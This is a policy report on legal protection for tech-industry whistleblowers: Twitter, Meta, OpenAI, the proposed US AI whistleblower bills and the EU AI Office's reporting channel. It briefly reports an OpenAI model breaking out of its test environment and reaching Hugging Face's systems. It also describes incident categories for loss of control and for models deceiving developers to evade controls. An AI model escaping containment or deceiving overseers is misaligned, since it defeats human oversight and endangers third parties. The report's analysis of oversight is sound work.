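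It is less clear how much Zatko contributed to the inquiry. The Justice Department defended it in court by pointing to the layoffs, the resignations and Musk's conduct, all of which came after Zatko had left. His complaint probably did more to start the inquiry than to supply its findings. The FTC does not appear to have charged Twitter with the breaches he described, and his complaint does not appear to have led to any public SEC case or Justice Department prosecution.

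The company has fought the order since 2023, accusing the FTC of harassment and of pressing Ernst & Young to reach a negative conclusion. David Roque, a partner at the firm, testified that he felt the agency was trying to influence the result in advance, but also that the conversations were about getting the right information. He gave other reasons for the firm's resignation. In November 2023 a federal magistrate judge refused to release the company from the FTC's monitoring because the court "lacks the power" to do so, according to Law360's *United States of America v. Twitter, Inc* (2022). Only the FTC can end its own order, at least initially.

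X Corp. therefore petitioned the FTC itself in May 2026. The company says it has answered more than 200 demand letters, produced over 22,000 documents and spent nearly $17 million on compliance. It also says that its new assessor, FTI Consulting, found no material noncompliance in the two years to May 2025, and that X has never violated the order. FTI's finding is evidence that the programme now works, but it covers a period that began 16 months after Zatko left, so it reveals little about whether he was right. X also argues that the FTC used the order to interrogate the company about journalists, and that the order diverts engineers from AI.

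The public had until 2 July to comment, after which the commissioners were to vote (FTC, 2026). In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Markey, senators pointed out that two Republican commissioners had called the 2022 order an "excellent settlement". No decision appears to have become public by early December. In June, the Supreme Court ruled that FTC commissioners are no longer independent of presidential authority, as Law360's *The End Of An 'Independent' FTC* explains. An insider considering going to the FTC now has more reason to ask how the president regards the company.

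### What Congress can do with a disclosure

Congress can make people testify. The Senate committee subpoenaed Zatko even though he was willing to appear. A subpoena can help a willing witness because a confidentiality agreement does not excuse anyone from a lawful demand for testimony. The committee invited Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, but did not subpoena him. He declined, saying that an appearance would jeopardise the company's litigation with Musk over the takeover.

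Congress can also publish the disclosures it receives. The Senate Judiciary Committee posted Zatko's disclosures and more than 40 exhibits for download on its *Data Security at Risk* (2022) page. Journalists, foreign regulators and private lawyers can therefore use the evidence, but insiders should assume that any documents they give a committee may end up online.

Members of Congress can also press an agency to act. On the day Zatko's disclosure became news, Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Khan to encourage an investigation of any breach of the 2011 order, though he had no power to require one (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2022). The disclosure helped to prompt an FTC investigation. Committees can investigate the regulator itself, too. After Republicans took control of the House in 2023, they demanded the FTC's records on its Twitter inquiry. In February 2024, the House Judiciary Committee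 (2024) told Khan that the single document she had produced did not satisfy its subpoena.

Only Congress could write the general rules that Zatko thought were missing. He told senators that technology companies treat one-time fines as "priced in", Roll Call (2022) reported. But at the same hearing Senator Amy Klobuchar listed the Senate's failures to pass bills on privacy, competition, agency funding and the protection of children, and said of the Senate's criticism of the agencies, "I think we better be putting the mirror on ourselves," according to Bloomberg Government's *Twitter Security Failings Spotlight Bills Stuck in ‘Purgatory’*.

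A congressional committee could not order Twitter to restrict access to its data, and it cannot reliably protect a private-sector employee who testifies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who give members of Congress information about suspected shareholder fraud or breaches of SEC rules. An employee who testifies only that a product is dangerous may have no federal retaliation claim.

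### The Meta insiders of 2023 to 2025

Five more people from Meta went public over the next three years. All dealt with Congress or the SEC, and most also dealt with the press.

| Insider | Who received the disclosure | Allegation | Meta's answer | What happened to the insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arturo Béjar, former engineering director and later a consultant to Instagram | Meta's top executives in 2021; the Wall Street Journal and a Senate subcommittee in November 2023 | In an internal survey, about one in eight Instagram users under 16 reported unwanted sexual advances in the past week, and executives did too little about it | Surveys of users' perceptions and counts of rule-breaking content measure different things, and it had introduced over 30 tools for teenagers and families | He had already left, in 2021 |
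| Sarah Wynn-Williams, former director of global public policy | The SEC; readers of her memoir, *Careless People*; a Senate subcommittee in April 2025 | Facebook developed censorship tools to win entry to China and misled Congress and investors about its dealings there | The claims were false, its past interest in China was public knowledge, and it does not operate its services there | An arbitrator barred her from promoting the book |
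| Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, virtual-reality researchers | Congress, with help from Whistleblower Aid; a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 | Meta's lawyers restricted research into harm to children in virtual reality, and a manager had evidence deleted | It had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022 | Both had left before they testified |
| Attaullah Baig, a security official at WhatsApp | Managers and Zuckerberg; the SEC; OSHA; a federal court in September 2025 | About 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data, in breach of an FTC order | It had dismissed him for poor performance, and his claims were distorted | He lost his job in February 2025, and a judge dismissed his retaliation claim in March 2026 |

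Béjar first took his survey results to his employer, emailing them to Zuckerberg on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. He says he never received a reply. Meta's distinction between perceptions and rule-breaking is valid. A teenager may report an advance that breaks no rule, or one in a private message that no moderator sees. But the survey results are more useful to a parent who wants to know how often strangers proposition children, and Meta's published figures did not include them.

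Wynn-Williams's 2017 severance agreement with Meta forbade her to disparage the company. The day after her memoir came out in March 2025, Meta persuaded an emergency arbitrator to order her to stop promoting it. The order did not bind the publisher, and the book became a bestseller. The law protected her complaint to the SEC, and she testified to the Senate four weeks after the order, but she had no such protection for promoting the book. In September 2025, a British member of Parliament, Louise Haigh, told the House of Commons that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach of the agreement. No public SEC action on her complaint appears to have followed.

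Sattizahn and Savage had a different difficulty, since part of their complaint was about research that Meta had not allowed, and they could not hand over studies that were never done. Their most specific example was an interview with a German family, in which a teenager said that strangers had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, through a virtual-reality headset. Sattizahn said that his boss had the recording deleted. Meta replied that privacy law requires a company to delete data about a child under 13 if it lacks a parent's consent. That may explain why the recording was deleted, but not why the finding also disappeared from the written report. The figure of 180 studies does not settle the dispute either, because lawyers may still have limited what the researchers could ask. A regulator with access to the headsets' safety data could have checked for itself, while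 the senators could only question the witnesses and ask Meta for an explanation.

Baig was in much the same position as Zatko. Meta, too, is under an FTC privacy order, from its $5 billion settlement in 2019, and in 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had "repeatedly violated its privacy promises". X Corp. quotes that allegation in its petition to argue that its own record is better. The FTC was therefore the agency whose order matched Baig's evidence. But his job protection came from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, so his retaliation claim depended on presenting a data security failure as a matter for investors.

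The 2023 and 2025 hearings gave supporters of the Kids Online Safety Act new evidence, but Béjar's testimony was not enough to get the bill through the House. The insiders' evidence had more effect in the courts.

### How insider evidence reached the state attorneys general

A state attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and can usually sue companies that deceive consumers. Like an SEC complaint, such a case needs a misleading statement, but the victims are the product's users rather than investors. The state can demand documents before it sues, and a court can order penalties and changes to the company's conduct.

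A group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people in November 2021, two months after the Facebook Files began. They cited the recent reports about Meta's internal research, so Haugen's disclosure helped to start the case. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court in California, after obtaining internal documents directly from the company. In their complaint, they compared Meta's low published figures for harmful content with the results of the survey that Béjar had sent to Zuckerberg. The states could have found the survey without him, so its presence in the complaint does not prove that he supplied it.

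Béjar's role at trial is much better documented. *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (Ruwitch, 2026) reports that he was the states' leading witness when the case reached a jury in Oakland in August 2026. He said the company's culture put user numbers ahead of measures to protect children. Law360's *Zuckerberg Can't Be Trusted On Kids' Safety Online, Jury Told* reports testimony that Zuckerberg ignored calls to make children's safety a priority while publicly promoting the company's safety practices.

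A week later, on 26 August, Meta settled with 47 states. It agreed to pay $17 billion and add stronger child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The deal ended the trial before Zuckerberg's expected testimony, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The timing is weak evidence that Béjar brought about the settlement, because Meta also had to consider Zuckerberg's appearance and the risk of a far larger verdict. The jury never decided whether Béjar was right.

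New Mexico took Meta to trial on its own and won twice. In March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had misled the public about the safety of children on its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. Béjar testified in that case as well. In September another New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, about data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and its investigation of outside app developers after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. The resulting fine was $25 billion, the largest Meta has ever faced, as PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported in October. Haugen's complaints to the SEC also covered hate speech and misinformation, but the overlap does not establish that the jury relied on her documents.

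The record supports a fairly strong claim about Béjar's influence on these cases, since he testified in two of the three trials. It supports a more limited claim about Haugen, whose disclosures prompted the states' investigation. There is no comparable public evidence that material from Wynn-Williams, Sattizahn, Savage or Baig decided any of the cases.

### What an order or a lawsuit adds

An agency can act faster on an insider's disclosure if it already has an order against the company, like the one on Twitter. If a security engineer sends a memo saying that thousands of colleagues can read users' private messages to an agency with no existing case against the company, the staff must first decide whether the memo describes anything illegal, then whether to open an investigation, and then how to get the company's records. If the agency already has an order, a lawyer there can send the company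 questions the same week and expect sworn answers in 14 days. The lawyer can also compare the memo with the duties written in the order, and any breach of them carries a penalty.

A pending lawsuit also lets a judge force the company to hand over documents and make its executives testify. The insider gives evidence under oath, the company's lawyers can cross-examine, and a jury may decide who is telling the truth. Meta could dismiss Béjar's Senate testimony with a statement to reporters, but in Oakland it had to answer him in a court that could find it liable.

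An FTC order and a state lawsuit each cover a limited subject. The FTC could use Twitter's order to ask about access to user data, but it would have had much more trouble using it to ask whether the platform's recommendations were dangerous. Either can also end while the problem remains, through a settlement or a petition like X Corp.'s. Both exist only because someone has already accused the company of something, so the first insider at a company with a clean record has neither and may have to wait a long time for one. Almost five years passed between the start of the attorneys general's investigation and Béjar's appearance in Oakland.

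## OpenAI, 2024: AI insiders without a regulator, and the bills in Congress since

No safety regulator or standing federal order governed OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, when researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems grew more capable. OpenAI's exit paperwork asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, putting nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI insiders.

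The threat was effective partly because OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange. Sayidali and colleagues explain that employees of such companies often depend on sales organised by the company to turn their equity into cash. After Vox reported on the paperwork in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI then released most former employees from the promise because of the press coverage, not because any statute required it.

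In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient "because they focus on illegal activity", while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements let them raise these risks only with the companies that might be ignoring them. Among other things, they asked AI companies to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.

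### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

Some OpenAI insiders did find a regulator to complain to, by objecting to the company's non-disclosure agreements instead of its technology. In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for "one or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers asked SEC chair Gary Gensler to enforce the agency's rules against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They had already filed a formal complaint.

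The lawyers behind the OpenAI complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, the SEC's ban on impeding reports to the agency, so unlike Haugen's lawyers, they did not have to argue that the company had misled investors. According to the letter, OpenAI's agreements banned criticism with no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them give up any whistleblower award. The lawyers wanted the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement and to make it tell past and present employees about their rights.

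According to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs*, the lawyers also relied on the Defend Trade Secrets Act and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. Employers are also supposed to mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements. Sarbanes-Oxley was a weaker basis for the complaint because its whistleblower provision mainly covers publicly traded companies, and OpenAI was not one.

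Rule 21F-17 fits an unlisted company better because it begins "No person may" and so isn't limited to listed companies. Unlisted companies still sell securities to investors, and often to their own staff, and securities fraud law covers those sales. The SEC had already used the rule against a private company in September 2023, when Monolith Resources, an energy and technology company, paid $225,000 over separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

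OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. The change helped people who left later, but it did not address the allegation that the earlier agreements had broken the rule.

On 22 July five senators asked Altman for information about the company's safety work, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, wrote to him on 1 August that the agreements "may be stifling your employees" from making protected disclosures to regulators (Grassley 2024).

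No SEC action against OpenAI over the agreements appears to have become public by December 2026. Yet the agency brought a record number of cases under the rule in fiscal year 2024, including one with an $18 million penalty, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

Even a complete victory would only have made OpenAI's employees surer of their right to tell the SEC about possible securities violations. An engineer who feared that a model could help someone build a biological weapon would still have had to explain what this had to do with investors.

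### No agency for catastrophic AI risk

No US federal agency has clear authority over catastrophic risks from AI, though several can act on parts of the problem. The FTC can pursue a company that lies about its safety tests, the SEC can do so if the lie matters to investors, and the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. But a company that releases a dangerous model and describes it honestly may have broken no federal law. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asks, but does not require, developers to submit their most advanced models for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

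During a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sayidali and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body.

It is also unclear which government body the employee should have gone to. Before the break-in, prosecutors could not have charged anyone with it, and no agency had a clear power to demand a more secure test environment. A week later, when the same evidence concerned a possible crime, it would have been much easier to decide where to take it.

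### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley introduced the Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), or S. 1792, in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced a House version. The Senate bill would forbid employers to punish employees or independent contractors, past or present, for reporting any of three things:

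- a breach of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The danger provision is the main advance on existing law, because the insider does not have to identify a broken rule. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls it the bill's most important feature.

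The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act for federal employees, so judges have had over three decades to interpret it. In 2010 a federal appeals court applied it in the case of a former chief of the US Park Police, who had warned that staff shortages endangered the public. The court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be.

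By that test, an employee who says only that AI may one day escape human control has probably said too little. An employee with logs of an unreleased model repeatedly breaking out of its test environment has a much stronger claim. Unlikely disasters are harder to judge, because their severity strengthens the insider's claim while their low odds and uncertain timing weaken it. The standard is still easier to meet than the one in California's SB 53, which concerns risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

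The words "failure to appropriately respond" create another problem. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, want Congress to delete them. They argue that an insider would have to prove both the danger and the inadequacy of the company's response, and that a company could use any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence. This somewhat overstates the burden, since the bill also protects insiders who reasonably but wrongly believe that the company has failed to respond. But the words could still hurt someone who goes to an agency on the day she discovers a danger, before the company has had a chance to respond.

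A report qualifies if it goes to the Attorney General, an appropriate regulatory official, a regulatory or law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. A report inside the company also qualifies if it goes to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. An AI engineer could therefore warn her manager first and still have a claim if the company fired her for it, unlike Paul Somers, who had no retaliation claim under the Dodd-Frank Act because he had reported only inside his company.

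The list of recipients does not include journalists or private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI models. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, and one of them reported being told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. A government laboratory that tests models but does not regulate anyone might also not qualify as a recipient.

An insider who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures from a law for airline workers. She would have to show that her report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision. The employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have made the same decision without the report. If the department did not decide within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury hear it. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority,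 double back pay with interest, and damages that include her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

Insiders could miss the deadline for complaining to the Labor Department, which they must do before they can sue. The airline procedures allow just 90 days for that complaint, and the bill does not appear to extend that period. The time limit that Gitau and colleagues give, six years from the retaliation or three years from the discovery of the relevant facts, whichever is later, applies to the lawsuit.

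The bill offers no whistleblower awards like the SEC's. A danger that breaks no law produces no fine to share.

### The defence bill and the House proposals

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, tried to attach the protections to the defence authorisation bill, which Congress passes almost every year. Their amendment, number 6115, is one of more than 200 that the Congressional Record (2026) lists for 24 June. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning that senators had not rejected it and could take it up later.

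Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment as nearly identical to S. 1792 and as the proposal's best chance of a vote. They also say it adds coverage of contractors, though S. 1792 already covers independent contractors. The defence bill was still open to additions in October, when the Center for American Progress urged Congress to include other AI provisions in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

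Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broader bill in the House's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). They released it on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft, before any formal introduction, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). One section would forbid retaliation against AI whistleblowers. Others cover what frontier developers would have to publish and how licensed private auditors would inspect them. The draft would also give a statutory basis to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would test models and analyse the auditors' reports.

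These duties would make an insider's report easier to use. Under the House draft, an AI insider could compare what she saw with the company's published safety framework and its audit, just as Zatko could compare what he saw at Twitter with an order the company had accepted. But the draft also has a section on the "federalization" of state laws that regulate the development of AI models. If Congress used it to override California's or New York's rules, some insiders could lose a recipient for their reports or a protection they already have.

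In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The last action listed on LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page is the bill's referral to two committees on 23 July. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). None of the Senate or House proposals described here appears to have become law by early December.

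### What the whistleblower bills leave out

Sayidali and colleagues support the bills but find three gaps in them. The first affects people who have not yet reported anything. S. 1792 would stop a company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against an insider who has made a protected disclosure, but the company could still ask everyone to sign one. In March 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when no court would enforce the agreements. Sayidali and colleagues therefore want an AI version of the SEC's rule, so that the government could act against the agreement itself. Such a rule would have helped Kokotajlo, because OpenAI presented him with the agreement before he had reported anything.

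The second gap concerns outsiders. AI companies rely on independent researchers to test their models but do not pay many of them. Suppose a researcher at an evaluation firm notices that a developer has published only its favourable test results. The developer cannot fire her, but it can cut off her access to the model, and S. 1792 gives her no claim against it. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They compare this to a federal law that protects employees of government contractors, who also report on an organisation that does not employ them.

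The third gap is that S. 1792 provides for double back pay but does not specify whether that includes equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. Suppose an engineer with a $300,000 salary loses $2 million in vested equity when her company fires her, and finds another job after a year. Double back pay on her salary would be $600,000, about a quarter of the $2.3 million she lost. A judge could add the equity as damages, but might decide that the value of shares in an unlisted company is too speculative. Sayidali and colleagues think that adding one sentence to the bill, naming the loss of equity as a form of retaliation, would resolve the problem.

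Gitau and colleagues propose several further changes.

| Proposed change | Problem it addresses | Comparable law |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Protect reports that a company has broken a state law on AI | S. 1792 covers only federal law, and states have regulated AI faster | The Whistleblower Protection Act covers "any law" |
| Presume retaliation if the employer acts within 90 days of a report | Employees struggle to prove an employer's motive | California's SB 497 |
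| Treat the withdrawal of visa sponsorship as retaliation | Many AI employees can stay in the United States only while an employer sponsors them | The POWER Act, a proposed federal law |
| Make deliberate retaliation a crime | The company, not the manager responsible, pays the damages | Statutes in Oklahoma and California |
| Protect some disclosures to the public | An insider has nowhere else to go if official recipients do nothing | The European Union's directive on whistleblowers |

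### Trade secrets, leaks and cost

The usual worry about such laws is that insiders will give away valuable secrets. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* treats this as a significant trade-off but concludes that S. 1792 safeguards employers' legitimate interests. In *Whistleblower protections for AI employees*, Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) also think well-designed protections can avoid the problem.

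A company could reasonably fear, though, that the design of an unreleased model would leak through Congress. S. 1792 protects disclosures to any member of Congress and does not say how the recipient must look after them. Copies of Haugen's SEC complaints and of the letter about OpenAI both reached journalists through Congress. One remedy is a government office or hotline for AI disclosures, which LawAI recommended to California in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025). Such an office could handle secrets securely and reduce the risk that they would reach competitors, so companies as well as insiders could gain from having a designated recipient.

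S. 1792 protects only a "lawful act" of disclosure, so trade secret law also poses a risk to insiders. The Defend Trade Secrets Act excuses someone who reveals a secret to an official to report a suspected violation of law. That exception does not cover an insider who reveals a secret to warn of a danger that breaks no law, so her employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful and therefore unprotected by S. 1792. A judge might well reject this argument because accepting it would defeat much of the bill's purpose, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding an exception for reports of danger.

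Another objection is the cost to employers. S. 1792 has no minimum company size and covers any breach of federal law related to the use of AI. A warehouse worker who reports that scheduling software has deprived staff of overtime pay might be protected, and employers would have to defend more such claims. Congress could limit the bill to companies that train the most advanced models, but that would leave out people who see those models used dangerously elsewhere.

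### Protection without an agency

Suppose S. 1792 becomes law as written. An engineer discovers that a model due for a cybersecurity test can probably escape its test environment, and she tells her manager. If the company fixes the problem, the law has helped without involving a regulator, because it made her less afraid to speak. If the company fires her for reporting it, she has a good claim to get her job back with double back pay.

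But the company might keep her on and run the test anyway. She could then send the evidence to the Justice Department or to a senator. Neither could order the company to postpone the test, and S. 1792 would not require either to reply. Her job would be safer than it is today, but the test would probably go ahead.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* points out that Congress has passed whistleblower laws for single industries before, including nuclear energy and airlines. Those industries already had safety regulators. A nuclear engineer can report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a reactor, and an airline mechanic can report to the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground an aircraft. S. 1792 takes its procedures from the airline law, but AI has no equivalent regulator.

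The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to make rules, receive companies' reports of safety incidents and oversee private auditors, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Reportable incidents include loss of control of a model and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The Under Secretary would almost certainly count as a "regulatory official" under S. 1792, so the two bills together would give the engineer both protection and a regulator responsible for the subject of her disclosure.

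The new office might still lack expertise. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the office would be "unprepared" and "underpowered", with fewer resources than CAISI would have had under the earlier draft. Congress could still change the bill, so this is more a criticism of the current text than a forecast. But an office with too few engineers would have to ask the company what the evidence meant, and the test could be over before the office had an answer.

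## The EU AI Office's reporting channel

The European Union already has an office similar to the one the FRONTIER Act would create in the United States. Its AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. On 24 November 2025 it opened an online tool that people who work with those companies can use to report them. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls this the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. AIWI is not a fully independent source, because it advised the Office on the channel's policies.

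The tool had been open for eight months by the end of July 2026, although some accounts from that summer describe it as new. The Commission last updated the tool's page on 31 July, around the time it was also publishing two routes for complaints by outsiders, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

### Who may use the tool, and for what

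To use the channel, a person needs a professional connection to a provider. The Commission's FAQ, quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025), lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders and members of a company's management or supervisory bodies. AIWI also includes contractors and suppliers, so an evaluator paid by a developer to test its model would probably qualify.

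Outsiders have to use one of the two complaint routes, and must give their names.

| Route | Who may use it | Subject | Anonymous? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whistleblower tool | People professionally connected to a provider | Providers of general-purpose models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Yes |
| Complaints tool | Any person or organisation | AI systems that the AI Office supervises, but not the duties of model providers | No |
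| Channel for downstream providers | Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model | The duties of model providers | No |

The Office mainly supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. An academic who obtains evidence that a developer skipped its safety evaluations, but has never worked with that developer, fits none of the three routes.

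The Office takes a broad view of what an insider may report. When the tool opened, the Commission invited information about practices that might violate the AI Act and about "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust." *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, similarly lists harmful practices as well as breaches of the rules on prohibited uses, transparency, high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

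The legal protection is narrower, because it covers only reports of breaches. But failing to address many dangers can breach the AI Act. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. An engineer who fears that a model could help someone build a biological weapon can therefore report that her employer has not properly assessed or reduced that risk, without having to explain how it relates to investors.

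The EU's whistleblower directive does not cover breaches of procurement rules that involve defence or security, according to a guide by Santeri Koivula and Karl Koch that applies the directive to the AI Act. Koivula is a fellow at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and Koch founded AIWI. Someone who works on a military contract should get legal advice before assuming that the directive protects them.

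### From the inbox to a reply

An insider can write in any official EU language, attach documents and leave out her name. According to the European Commission, the tool gives her a secure inbox where she can follow the progress of her report and answer the Office's questions while staying anonymous. This matters because technical evidence usually needs explanation. If the staff cannot tell which version of a model produced a log, for example, they can ask her.

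Summaries of the Commission's deadlines differ slightly. AIWI writes that the Office confirms receipt within seven days, while Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, gives seven working days. Pingen adds that the Office should tell the insider within 14 working days whether the matter falls within its powers, a step AIWI leaves out. Both say that the Office gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

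Suppose an engineer in Paris submits a report on Monday 7 September 2026. By Pingen's account, she should receive a confirmation by 16 September and know by 25 September whether the Office can handle the case. By early December, or early March if the case is exceptional, the Office should tell her what it has done. This is far better than the SEC's indefinite silence, but still slow for someone worried about a model that her company plans to release in October. The Office is, however, free to act before it replies to her.

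AIWI says three dedicated staff members receive all reports and need the insider's consent to share identifying information with third parties. The Office volunteered to meet the confidentiality standards that the directive sets for national authorities, a step AIWI describes as unprecedented for an EU-level body. AIWI says it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

The consent rule is easier to apply to a name than to a document. The three staff members will often need colleagues to judge the technical evidence, and a log that only four engineers could open may identify its source to anyone who knows the company. If the Office acts against the company, it has a right to defend itself. PPC Land found that a company accused through the channel for downstream providers can obtain access to the case file. That channel's privacy statement does not cover whistleblower reports, but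 any penalty that relies on an insider's document raises the same problem. An insider would be wise to use the inbox to tell the staff which files could expose her and ask how they plan to use them.

Under the European Union's directive, an insider who reports anonymously and whose employer later identifies her has the same legal protection as one who gave her name. She would have to prove that she made the report, so she should keep the confirmation somewhere other than a work computer. Koivula and Koch point out that some national authorities refuse anonymous reports, which is one reason to prefer the AI Office.

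### Legal protection since 2 August 2026

For its first eight months, the tool offered secrecy but little certain protection. The Commission told potential users that the law did not yet protect them if an employer punished them for breaking a confidentiality agreement to report a breach of the AI Act. That changed on 2 August 2026, when Article 87 of the Act extended the whistleblower directive to reports of such breaches. The purpose, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 172*, is to protect the people who make these reports.

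AIWI argued in 2025 that the directive already covered the AI Act, because it covers product safety law and the AI Act is a product safety law. The Commission more cautiously held that only some reports qualified, such as those that also concerned product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security. The disagreement no longer affects new reports, but it could still matter to someone who, for example, used the tool in January 2026 and lost their job over it.

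An insider who reports now on reasonable grounds keeps her protection even if the Office finds no breach. The directive also protects people who report to an EU body, such as the Office, in the same way as those who report to a national authority.

An insider has to enforce her protection against retaliation under national law. The AI Office cannot order a company to reinstate her. An engineer in Dublin would bring her claim under Irish law and an engineer in Munich under German law, and these laws vary in quality. According to Koivula and Koch, the Commission found in 2024 that several countries needed to improve the range of subjects their laws covered and their measures against retaliation.

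Article 87 creates a further difficulty if a national statute lists the EU laws it covers and parliament has not yet added the AI Act. An employer could then argue that the statute does not protect a report about an AI model. A judge would probably try to read the statute in line with EU law, but the employee would need a lawsuit to find out. Koivula and Koch expected the strongest protection to come from reporting to a national authority, which could pass the case to Brussels. They wrote before the AI Office had opened its tool, when Ireland had not yet designated a body to receive reports on AI. A cautious insider with evidence about an advanced model could report to both the AI Office and a national authority, if her country has a suitable one.

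The right to go public when an authority has not acted by its feedback deadline is also less certain here. The AI Office took on its deadlines voluntarily, so a company could dispute whether missing them has the same legal effect. Someone who plans to speak to a newspaper after three months without an answer from the AI Office should ask a lawyer first.

### An employee in California

Most leading AI companies employ the bulk of their technical staff outside the EU, and the Office accepts reports from those employees too. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world’s first whistleblower mailbox for AI* says that AI workers in the United States may use the channel, but the Office cannot protect them from retaliation.

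An engineer in San Francisco who uses the channel gets secrecy and a reader who knows the subject. If her employer identifies her and fires her, she has no claim under the directive unless EU law governs her employment. Her citizenship makes no difference. By Koivula and Koch's account, the directive would protect a colleague who made the same disclosure after moving from the Dublin office and keeping an Irish contract.

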